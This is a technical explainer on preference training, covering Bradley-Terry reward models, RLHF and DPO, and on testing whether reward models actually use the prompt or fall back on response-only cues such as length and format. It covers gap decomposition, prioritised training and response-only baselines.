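# Testing whether preference-trained models use the context they are given

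## Preference training and what it means to use the context

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they collect judgements in which a person or another AI model looks at a request and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Each comparison consists of a context, a chosen response and a rejected response. The context is everything the judge should take into account when comparing the responses. It can be as simple as a one-line question, but it can also include an image, a document, the earlier conversation or facts about the person asking.

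A model trained on preference data should learn which response is better in which context. But it can often guess the label from the two responses alone, because the better one also tends to be longer, tidier or friendlier. The model can then fit most of its training comparisons with a ranking of responses that hardly changes with the context.

### From comparisons to scores

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison. Write $x$ for the context, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ in context $x$. Then

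$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

A reward model is a model that supplies $r$. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number, and then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

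$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the reason for starting from a language model: a useful score requires an understanding of the prompt and of whether the response suits it. The loss contains no such requirement. The context appears in it as an argument of $r$, and a function can have an argument that makes no difference to its value.

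The formula depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to $r$ any quantity that depends only on the context leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A reward model could therefore score all answers to hard questions low and all answers to easy questions high, yet rank any two responses the same way whatever the prompt. Its raw scores would vary widely with the prompt even though its preferences did not depend on it, so a test of whether a preference uses the context has to measure the gap.

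### From scores to a trained model

The language model that produces the responses goes by the name of "policy", written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ in context $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

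The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

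$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses and drops out of the gap, which is fortunate, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula then yields the DPO loss:

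$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$, measures how much more likely training has made a response. Suppose the chosen response has become four times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response half as likely. The gap between their implicit rewards is then $\beta \ln 8$, or about 0.21 for $\beta = 0.1$, and the implied probability of the recorded choice is 55%.

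A DPO-trained model is also an implicit reward model, and researchers can test it as one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models relied more on the specific words in a response, and they generally ranked responses less accurately than the explicit ones when paraphrasing or translation changed the wording but kept the meaning.

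### Why a preference should often be conditional

A model could answer the question "How do I list hidden files in the terminal?" with a 300-word tutorial that explains how to open a terminal, what a hidden file is and how to read the output, or with just `ls -a`. Both responses are correct, and neither is better in general. The tutorial is clearly better for someone who has never opened a terminal, but it would slow down a system administrator in a hurry.

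The reward gap is the tutorial's score minus the one-liner's. Suppose it is +2 for the beginner. A reward model that handles the case properly gives a negative gap for the administrator. If the gap is still +2, the model has a fixed preference for tutorials, and the description of the user has no effect. If the gap is +1, the context has changed the gap, but the model still scores the tutorial higher. Tests therefore have to separate the context-free component of the gap, which stays the same whatever the context, from the context-dependent component, which changes.

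Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many preference judgements, perhaps most, are conditional, meaning that they depend on the circumstances. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances. For example, which answer to a medical question is better may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and which advice on etiquette is better depends on the country. When these circumstances are not specified, annotators may judge by different assumptions, which may help explain why they agree with one another in only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets.

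*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much missing context matters in practice. It draws 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, of which three language models all classified 1,881 as needing more context to be answered well. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash then answered without that context. AI judges that saw only the query preferred Gemini by 53% to 39%, but when they also saw facts about the user and the purpose of the query, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. Human judges' preferences hardly changed between these two conditions, and reversed only when the two models had also seen the context while writing. The AI judges' reversal still shows how much a verdict can depend on information the query leaves out.

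Such cases are difficult for reward models even when the prompt states what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes tasks with four responses each, in clearly different styles, and adds a prompt for each response that makes that response the right one. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for precise legal wording, and a long, casual one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ordered 70% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The type of reward model also mattered here. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored 63% on pairs, while its DPO-trained relative scored 55%.

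### Kinds of context, and what can stand in for them

The user's expertise is one of several kinds of context. For each kind, a different sort of response looks good in isolation but doesn't fit the context.

| Context | What a judge needs it for | A response that looks good without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Does the response answer this question? | A clear answer to a neighbouring question |
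| Image | Does the description match the picture? | A fluent caption for a typical scene |
| Retrieved document | Do the claims rest on the supplied text? | A confident answer from general knowledge |
| Conversation | Does the response follow from earlier turns? | Sound advice that the user has already tried |
| User facts | Do the level, length and assumptions suit this person? | A tutorial for an expert |

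Several kinds of context can occur together. The reward models in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), for instance, score each response against an instruction, a retrieved legal text and a question.

Other features can be detected from the response alone, and a model can use them in place of the context if they tend to occur in chosen responses. Length is the best documented of these. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale, comparing only responses to the same prompt. With other measured features held equal, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, measured by the similarity of text embeddings. These are associations, and raters also perceived the longer responses as more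 factual and informative, so part of the length effect may come from real content.

However, human raters did not reward length uniformly. They gave it more weight when prompts were longer or conversations covered controversial topics, and less weight if they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. A model that learns a single bonus for length captures only the average. Removing the bonus does not fully solve the problem, because users sometimes specify the length and format they want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of suppressing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. The bias can also favor short responses. When a response's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as is common when a language model serves as its own reward model, every extra token lowers the score.

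Format has a similar effect. Lists and headings were worth 1.93 points in the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They also rewrote responses to amplify one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The human figure comes from only 100 pairs per feature, but the difference in sign suggests that training can turn a modest pattern in the data into a much stronger one in the model.

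Tone is a weaker cue. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses are slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones, with a large overlap. Detecting flattery can require the prompt, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote, but stock phrases of agreement are visible without it. Fluency is another cue. Chen and colleagues found that responses free of defects such as truncation and repetition earned higher ratings, and they point to psychological research in which text that is easy to read made a better impression whatever its substance. A reward model can add up several weak cues, so none needs to be decisive by itself. For that reason, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, tone and flattery together as "shortcuts" that hold in the training data and fail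 elsewhere.

### Three questions

A complaint that a model "ignores the context" can be about the data, the learned preference or the text the model writes. Each needs a different test, so it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Do the data require the context? This is a question about a dataset: how many of its labels could a predictor get right from the responses alone?
2. Does the learned preference use the context? This is a question about a trained reward model, explicit or implicit: does the reward gap between two responses change, in the right direction, when the context changes?
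3. Does the output depend on the context? This is a question about the policy: does it write different things in different contexts, in ways that fit them?

In the terminal example, if all the users in a dataset are beginners, "pick the tutorial" fits every label. If half are experts and every example has the same two responses, no rule based on the responses alone can get more than half the labels right. With four beginners to every expert, "pick the tutorial" is right 80% of the time, which would be a respectable accuracy for a reward model.

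That 80% is weak evidence of what a model has learned, because a model could reach it by never taking the user into account or by doing so and making mistakes. A reward model built on a capable language model may well use the context even when the dataset does not require it. Conversely, a model may not use the context even when every comparison comes with a real question. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in two of a strong reward model's training datasets with other prompts and found that the reward gaps still centred on their original values.

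A model trained on a preference that ignores the context can still produce output that depends on it. This is because the exact solution behind DPO multiplies the probabilities of a reference model, which already responds to the prompt, by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the tutorial and the one-liner are the only possible responses, and the reference model gives experts the one-liner 90% of the time and beginners the tutorial 90% of the time. Add a reward gap of +2 in favour of the tutorial, the same for everyone. With $\beta = 1$, experts now get the tutorial 45% of the time and beginners get it 98.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figure for experts rises to 86%, and most of the difference between the two groups disappears. Someone who tested only the output at $\beta = 1$ would find a model that adapts to its users and might miss that training had weakened this adaptation.

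A preference that uses the context does not ensure good output. Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to tell Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once, from other orderings of the points. Whether an ordering is such a cycle depends on the graph in the prompt. The model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly when used as an implicit reward model, but it generated no correct cycles. Its incorrect outputs could still have differed from graph to graph, so this result does not show that the model ignored the graph when generating them.

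Training can also make a model's reasoning depend less on its input. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, without preference data, on planning, mathematics and web tasks. The agents' written reasoning could stay varied for any one input while becoming nearly interchangeable across inputs, and entropy, the usual measure of variety, did not detect the change. The agents were rewarded for succeeding at the task. When rewards differed little between attempts at the same input, the parts of the training objective that act the same way on all inputs dominated the updates, and the reasoning drifted towards templates.

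## How a model can fit its preference data without the context

A reward model's score can depend on the context, on the response and on how well the two go together. A simple decomposition keeps these apart:

$$r(x,y) = \mu + a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The constant $\mu$ is the average score. The context effect $a(x)$ is the average score in context $x$ minus $\mu$, and the response effect $b(y)$ is the average score of response $y$ across contexts minus $\mu$. The interaction $c(x,y)$ is the score of $y$ in $x$ minus the sum of the other three terms. Statisticians split two-way tables this way, and they make the split unique by requiring $a$ and $b$ to average to zero, and $c$ to average to zero across responses for every context and across contexts for every response.

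Subtracting the scores of two responses in the same context gives the reward gap:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[b(y_1) - b(y_2)\big] + \big[c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the context-free component and the second is the context-dependent component. Only $c$ can make a preference conditional. The context reverses a preference only when the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and a larger magnitude.

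How much of a gap counts as context-free depends on the mix of contexts in the average. If beginners and experts are equally common, the reward model that favours the terminal tutorial by 2 for beginners and by 1 for experts has a context-free component of 1.5, and the context adds 0.5 for beginners and subtracts 0.5 for experts. With nine beginners to every expert, the same model has a context-free component of 1.9, and the context adds 0.1 for beginners and subtracts 0.9 for experts.

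### The context effect cancels

The table gives the scores of two invented reward models for the same two responses under two prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| A | Second | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | First | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| B | Second | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In model A, both scores fall by 3 when the prompt changes, but the gap between them stays at 2, so the model gives response 1 an 88% chance of winning under either prompt. Someone who looked only at the scores might think the model's preference depends heavily on the prompt. Here $\mu = 2.5$, $a = \pm 1.5$, $b = \pm 1$ and $c = 0$. Model B has the same average score under each prompt as model A, and therefore the same $a$, but its $b$ is zero and its $c$ is $\pm 1$, so its preference depends entirely on the prompt.

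Since $a(x)$ drops out of the gap, it also drops out of the training loss, so no number of comparisons within contexts can determine it. The network still outputs some value for it, which depends on the initial weights and whatever else the network learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt. For the same reason, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts.

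The context effect doesn't change the optimal policy either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the context have the same optimal policy. During reinforcement learning, though, a large context effect makes the updates noisier, which is why developers often subtract a baseline from the reward.

Comparisons across contexts would constrain $a(x)$, because the gap between the two scores would include $a(x_1) - a(x_2)$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose asking annotators whether one response suits its prompt better than another response suits a different prompt. They find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt and show that, under fairly general assumptions, pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes them easier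 to label correctly. Such comparisons would make scores more comparable between prompts, but they would not force a model to learn $c$, because $a$ and $b$ together might fit the new labels.

### Why the loss can fall on the responses alone

The comparisons constrain only the sum of $b$ and $c$, and only where the data contain a comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to matching the preference probabilities in the data, with each combination of a context and a response pair weighted by how often it occurs. A combination that never occurs has zero weight. If annotators compared the tutorial and the one-liner only on behalf of beginners, even unlimited judgements would not determine the gap for experts.

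Almost every response in a preference dataset is compared with only one other response, under one prompt. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset with $N$ prompt-response pairs typically has only $N/2$ comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models had been compared in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a reward model can lower its loss using the responses alone. The space of possible responses is so large that different examples nearly always contain different pairs, and the loss falls whenever the reward gap within each pair grows. If every chosen response has $b = g/2$, every rejected one has $b = -g/2$, and $c$ is zero, the loss on each example is $\ln(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 0.693 at $g = 0$, 0.127 at $g = 2$ and 0.018 at $g = 4$.

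Suppose we pool all the contexts and draw an arrow from each chosen response to the response it beat. Then $b$ alone can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero exactly when the arrows never form a closed loop, since that is when a single ranking of the responses agrees with every label. No loop can form if every response occurs only once. The smallest possible loop is one pair of responses with opposite labels in two contexts.

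Memorising a separate value of $b$ for every response would be useless for new responses. A context-free preference that generalises has to rest on features that recur, such as length or format. Training tends somewhat to favour such features. The gradient has the same strength, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, on both components of a pair's gap, but every example with a longer chosen response strengthens a bonus for length, while only a few examples support a rule such as "experts want the bare command". Once the length bonus has brought a pair's gap to 3, the gradient strength for that pair is 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the pair contributes little to learning anything else. This is only a tendency, since a capable pretrained model may still learn $c$ easily.

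The way developers produce pairs can even make a context-free reward the right answer for the data. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which the chosen and rejected responses come independently from a "good" and a "bad" generator, with probabilities $p_+(y \mid x)$ and $p_-(y \mid x)$. The score that fits such data is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the good generator differs from the bad one by the same stylistic tilt on every prompt, so that $p_+(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p_-(y \mid x)\,e^{s(y)}$. The score is then $s(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The interaction between prompt and response is zero, so a model that fit unlimited data perfectly would learn only to prefer the good generator's style.

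The evidence that something like this happens to real reward models comes from Mao and colleagues' prompt replacement experiment. When they replaced the prompts with random ones, the gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B stayed centred near their original values. So the responses dominate the gap, but it is less clear that the model is making a mistake. A random prompt usually has nothing to do with either response, and if both are off-topic, it may be reasonable to keep preferring the better-written one. A harder test would use a prompt that makes the other response the right one.

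### Extracting the context-free component

To work with the context-free component, Mao and colleagues need to quantify it. They summarize it as which response the reward model would prefer if the prompt were unknown.

Mao and colleagues reject comparing two responses by averaging each one's score over prompts and subtracting one average from the other. In their example, response 1 scores 1,000,000 and response 2 scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand. Under all the others, response 1 scores 0 and response 2 scores 1. The average scores are 1,000 and 0.999, so response 1 looks far better, although response 2 wins under 99.9% of prompts. They attribute the problem to the arbitrary shift in scores, because scores under different prompts may not be on the same scale and so shouldn't be added. The shift is only part of the problem, though, because a single extreme gap can dominate any plain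 average. Averaging the gap between the two responses under each prompt would remove every shift and still give 999.

Their solution is to average probabilities, which cannot go above 1. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the two responses in context $x_i$, and give each context a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The context-free component is the number $d$ for which

$$\sum_i w_i\, \sigma(\Delta_i - d) = \frac{1}{2}$$

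The context-dependent component, $\Delta_i - d$, is meant to contain no overall preference between the responses. It favours the first response in some contexts and the second in others, and on average it gives each a probability of one half.

Mao and colleagues derive this condition from mutual information, treating the preference label implied by each component as a random variable. The label from the context-dependent component must share no information with the label the model would give without seeing the prompt, and the label from the context-free component must contain no information from the prompt. A useless split also meets these requirements if one component is infinitely large and the other infinitely negative, because both labels are then constant. To exclude it, they also require the context-dependent label to be as uncertain as possible across the dataset, and they prove that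 the equation above gives an optimal split.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without training another model. For example, suppose three equally weighted contexts have gaps of 2, 1 and −0.5. The average probability is 0.663 at $d = 0$ and 0.471 at $d = 1$, so the value of $d$ that makes it one half lies between them. The search finds $d \approx 0.855$, where the three probabilities are about 0.759, 0.536 and 0.205. Subtracting $d$ from the gaps gives context-dependent components of 1.145, 0.145 and −1.355. The last outweighs $d$ and reverses the preference in that context.

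The plain mean of these gaps is 0.833, so the two methods hardly differ when the gaps are moderate. They differ greatly in the example with the extreme score, where $d$ is about −1 and correctly favours response 2.

The weights matter more. In principle, the weight of a context should be the probability that it was the prompt, given the two responses. This depends on how likely the prompt is to produce them, so prompts on unrelated subjects get almost no weight. When the responses come from a language model whose parameters are available, its token probabilities determine the weights. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues approximate the weights by giving the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and dividing the rest equally among the other sampled prompts, even those unrelated to the responses.

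Suppose that the gap of 2 in the example belongs to the original prompt, and set $p = 0.8$. The other two contexts get 0.1 each, and $d$ rises from 0.855 to about 1.71. At $p = 1$, $d$ is 2, and the whole gap counts as context-free. Mao and colleagues defend setting $p = 1$ as a pessimistic estimate, because when a preference has appeared with only one prompt, nothing confirms that it depends on the prompt. This is a sensible precaution in training, but a large $d$ can then reflect the chosen weights as much as the model, and values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same weights.

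Mao and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its assumption that the two influences add. They might combine differently in a real reward model, so the paper does not use the context-dependent component alone as a score. Mao and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial reward that multiplied a context-dependent score by the length of the response. The extracted $d$ was no longer exact, but most pairs with a shorter chosen response still got the smaller values, as they should when the bias favours length.

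### Training first on what the responses do not settle

The algorithm uses $d$ to decide which examples to train on. It computes $d$ for each example under the current reward model, taking the gap as chosen minus rejected. If $d is below a threshold, the example enters the next batch. If $d$ is above the threshold, the model already prefers the chosen response whatever the prompt, and the example returns to the pool, where it can be reconsidered a limited number of times. After each batch, the algorithm sorts the recent values of $d$ into a low and a high cluster and shifts the threshold towards the boundary between them.

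Two experiments with built-in biases test the mechanism. Both use SHP, a public preference dataset, and a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, Mao and colleagues selected the data so that the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, $d$ rose quickly for these pairs and fell for the other 20%, while the context-dependent component grew only gradually. Prioritised training picked more of the pairs with a shorter chosen response, and $d$ stayed near 0 for both groups.

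The second experiment added a request to the prompts of half the examples, asking for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the labels to match. Ordinary training on this mixture produced a strong context-free preference for the responses that annotators had originally rejected. Prioritised training, which favoured the original examples, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

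The table shows average percent accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons. RRM is a competing method that adds mismatched prompt-response pairs to the training data.

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 80% longer chosen | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6 | – | 55.8 |
| SHP with reversed labels | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4 | – | 51.6 |
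| SHP | Llama 3 8B | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| SHP | Mistral 7B | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| RLHFlow, 300,000 pairs | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RLHFlow, 300,000 pairs | Mistral 7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |

Without the reversed examples, ordinary training in the second row reached 52.0%. All figures are means of three runs, and in most rows the improvement over ordinary training is several times the standard deviation. Mao and colleagues chose the best of four threshold settings, but scores on SHP differed by only two points across the four, too little to explain a nine-point gain.

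The better reward models also led to better policies. Mao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of several generated responses, trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO, and measured its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2. This was 30.5% with the ordinary reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with prioritised training. The last two are within a standard deviation of each other, so prioritised training did about as well as RRM on this measure. It had a clearer lead on the second turn of conversations in MT-Bench, where it scored 8.03 out of ten, compared with 7.46 for RRM and 6.51 for the ordinary reward model.

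These benchmarks measure accuracy, not dependence on the context. Postponing examples the model already gets right could help simply by concentrating training on harder ones. The artificial datasets are better evidence for the proposed mechanism because the source of the context-free preference is known in them and Mao and colleagues tracked both components during training.

### What a context-free reward does to the policy

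Now suppose that training has gone all the way, and a model has learned a preference with no interaction at all, so that $r(x,y) = \mu + a(x) + b(y)$. Putting this reward into the exact solution behind DPO gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\mu + a(x) + b(y))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(\mu + a(x) + b(y'))/\beta}}$$

The factor $e^{(\mu + a(x))/\beta}$ occurs in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. What remains is

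$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{b(y)/\beta}}{Z_b(x)}, \qquad Z_b(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{b(y')/\beta}$$

In any given context, the policy is proportional to the reference policy times $e^{b(y)/\beta}$. Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes $Z_b(x)$ as well:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(b(y_1) - b(y_2))/\beta}$$

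Training multiplies the odds of one response over another by the same number in every context. In the terminal example, with a fixed gap of 2 in favour of the tutorial and $\beta = 1$, that number is about 7.4 for both experts and beginners. The odds of the tutorial were 81 times as high for beginners as for experts before training, and they still are afterwards. All of the trained model's adaptation to the user therefore comes from the reference model.

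This explains how a policy can stay on topic even when the learned preference ignores the topic. Suppose the reference model gives an off-topic response odds of one in a million against a relevant one, but the off-topic response has a context-free reward advantage of 1 because of its style. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises them to only about 1 in 45. If the advantage is 2, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, and the policy produces the off-topic response rather than the relevant one almost every time. A context-free preference can therefore go unnoticed in the output until the reward gap is large relative to $\beta$.

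DPO's formula allows context-free preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, its implicit reward can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. Real training also stops short of the exact solution, so the multiplier will vary somewhat between contexts.

The implicit reward has its own version of the shift. For the policy above it equals

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = b(y) - \beta \log Z_b(x)$$

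The score of a single response changes with the context through $Z_b(x)$ even though every preference stays the same. Measuring the gap removes this effect, but the ratio of two probabilities can still be very unstable when a response is paired with a prompt it doesn't belong to, because both probabilities are then tiny. Mao and colleagues did not apply their decomposition to DPO-trained models for this reason.

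The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed the opposite combination. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit reward model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even though training has raised the probability of a correct response by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 148. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need nearly seven million attempts to find one, although its preference depends on the prompt exactly as it should.

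### When a context-free component is legitimate

Some of what $b(y)$ contains belongs there. If two answers give the same correct information but one is garbled, a reward model should favour the clear one under almost any prompt. This preference is close to what Sen called a basic value judgement, and it would be odd to require the model to work it out again for each context.

People who design human evaluations make a similar distinction. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in Quebec French, includes a standard questionnaire that classifies quality criteria by whether they apply to an output in its own right, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. Grammaticality is in the first group, since a sentence can be grammatical and still be wrong or nonsensical. Whether the input contains the answer to a generated question is in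 the second, and factual accuracy is in the third. A context-free component can therefore reward grammaticality directly, but one that seems to reward relevance to the prompt must be using a substitute for it.

Even the preference for correct grammar has exceptions, such as when a user asks for typical mistakes by learners of English. The preference for clarity has more. Sentences that contradict each other are bad for every reader, but defining each technical term helps a newcomer and slows down a specialist, so part of what people call clarity belongs in $c$. Whether a preference is safe to apply everywhere also depends on where people will use the model. A bonus for detailed answers may do no harm in a tool for beginners, but it may become a fault when the same reward model trains a general assistant.

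The size of the context-dependent component also matters. Suppose a fluent but incorrect answer has a context-free advantage of 1 over a clumsy but correct one. If the context-dependent component favours the correct answer by 3, the correct answer wins by 2. If it favours the correct answer by only 0.5, the fluent answer wins, and an otherwise reasonable preference for good prose leads the model to the wrong choice.

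The comparisons alone cannot show which kind of preference a model has learned. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who pay limited attention and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent this default perfectly. When the default outweighs the difference in quality that an annotator noticed, it reverses the annotator's considered judgement. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and default explain the same choices equally well.

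Mao and colleagues regard any large context-free gap as prejudice. Their algorithm cannot distinguish a bonus for length from a bonus for coherent sentences, so it postpones examples of both kinds. This seems to have done little harm on the datasets they tried, perhaps because a pretrained language model needs few examples to recognise coherent sentences.

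## Baselines that see only the responses

Training a model without the contexts is a direct way to test whether a preference dataset requires them. Researchers delete the context from every training and test example, train a new model on the remaining response pairs, and count how often it picks the chosen response in held-out pairs. They compare this accuracy with chance, which is 50% if the responses appear in random order, and with the accuracy of a full model that has the same architecture and training settings but also gets the contexts. If the response-only baseline reaches 68% and the full model 72%, the responses alone are enough for 18 of the full model's 22 points above chance.

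A baseline with a weaker architecture may miss cues the full model can exploit. All pairs that share a prompt should go together in either the training set or the test set, because the baseline could otherwise recognise a response it has already seen win. The baseline also has to be a new model trained on responses alone, because deleting the prompt from a finished reward model tests that model rather than the data, and gives it a kind of input it never had in training.

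### Origins in natural language inference

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the labels right, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%. The classifier had learned patterns in how the workers wrote hypotheses for each label, such as adding "not" to contradict a premise.

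Poliak and colleagues published similar results the same year. According to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), their largest effects were in datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. Hypotheses written by language models show similar effects. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. This matters for preference data because models write most of the responses in it.

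### How much the context adds

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what the context contributes, since it registers a change only when the model switches from one response to the other. Log loss is finer. It is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Write $L$ for the recorded choice, $R$ for the pair of responses and $X$ for the context. The conditional usable information in the context is then

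$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to L \mid R) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid R, X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest expected log loss that any model of type $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with the inputs after the bar. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced this quantity to study what neural networks represent, building on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). To estimate it, one trains the response-only baseline and the full model and subtracts the second held-out log loss from the first.

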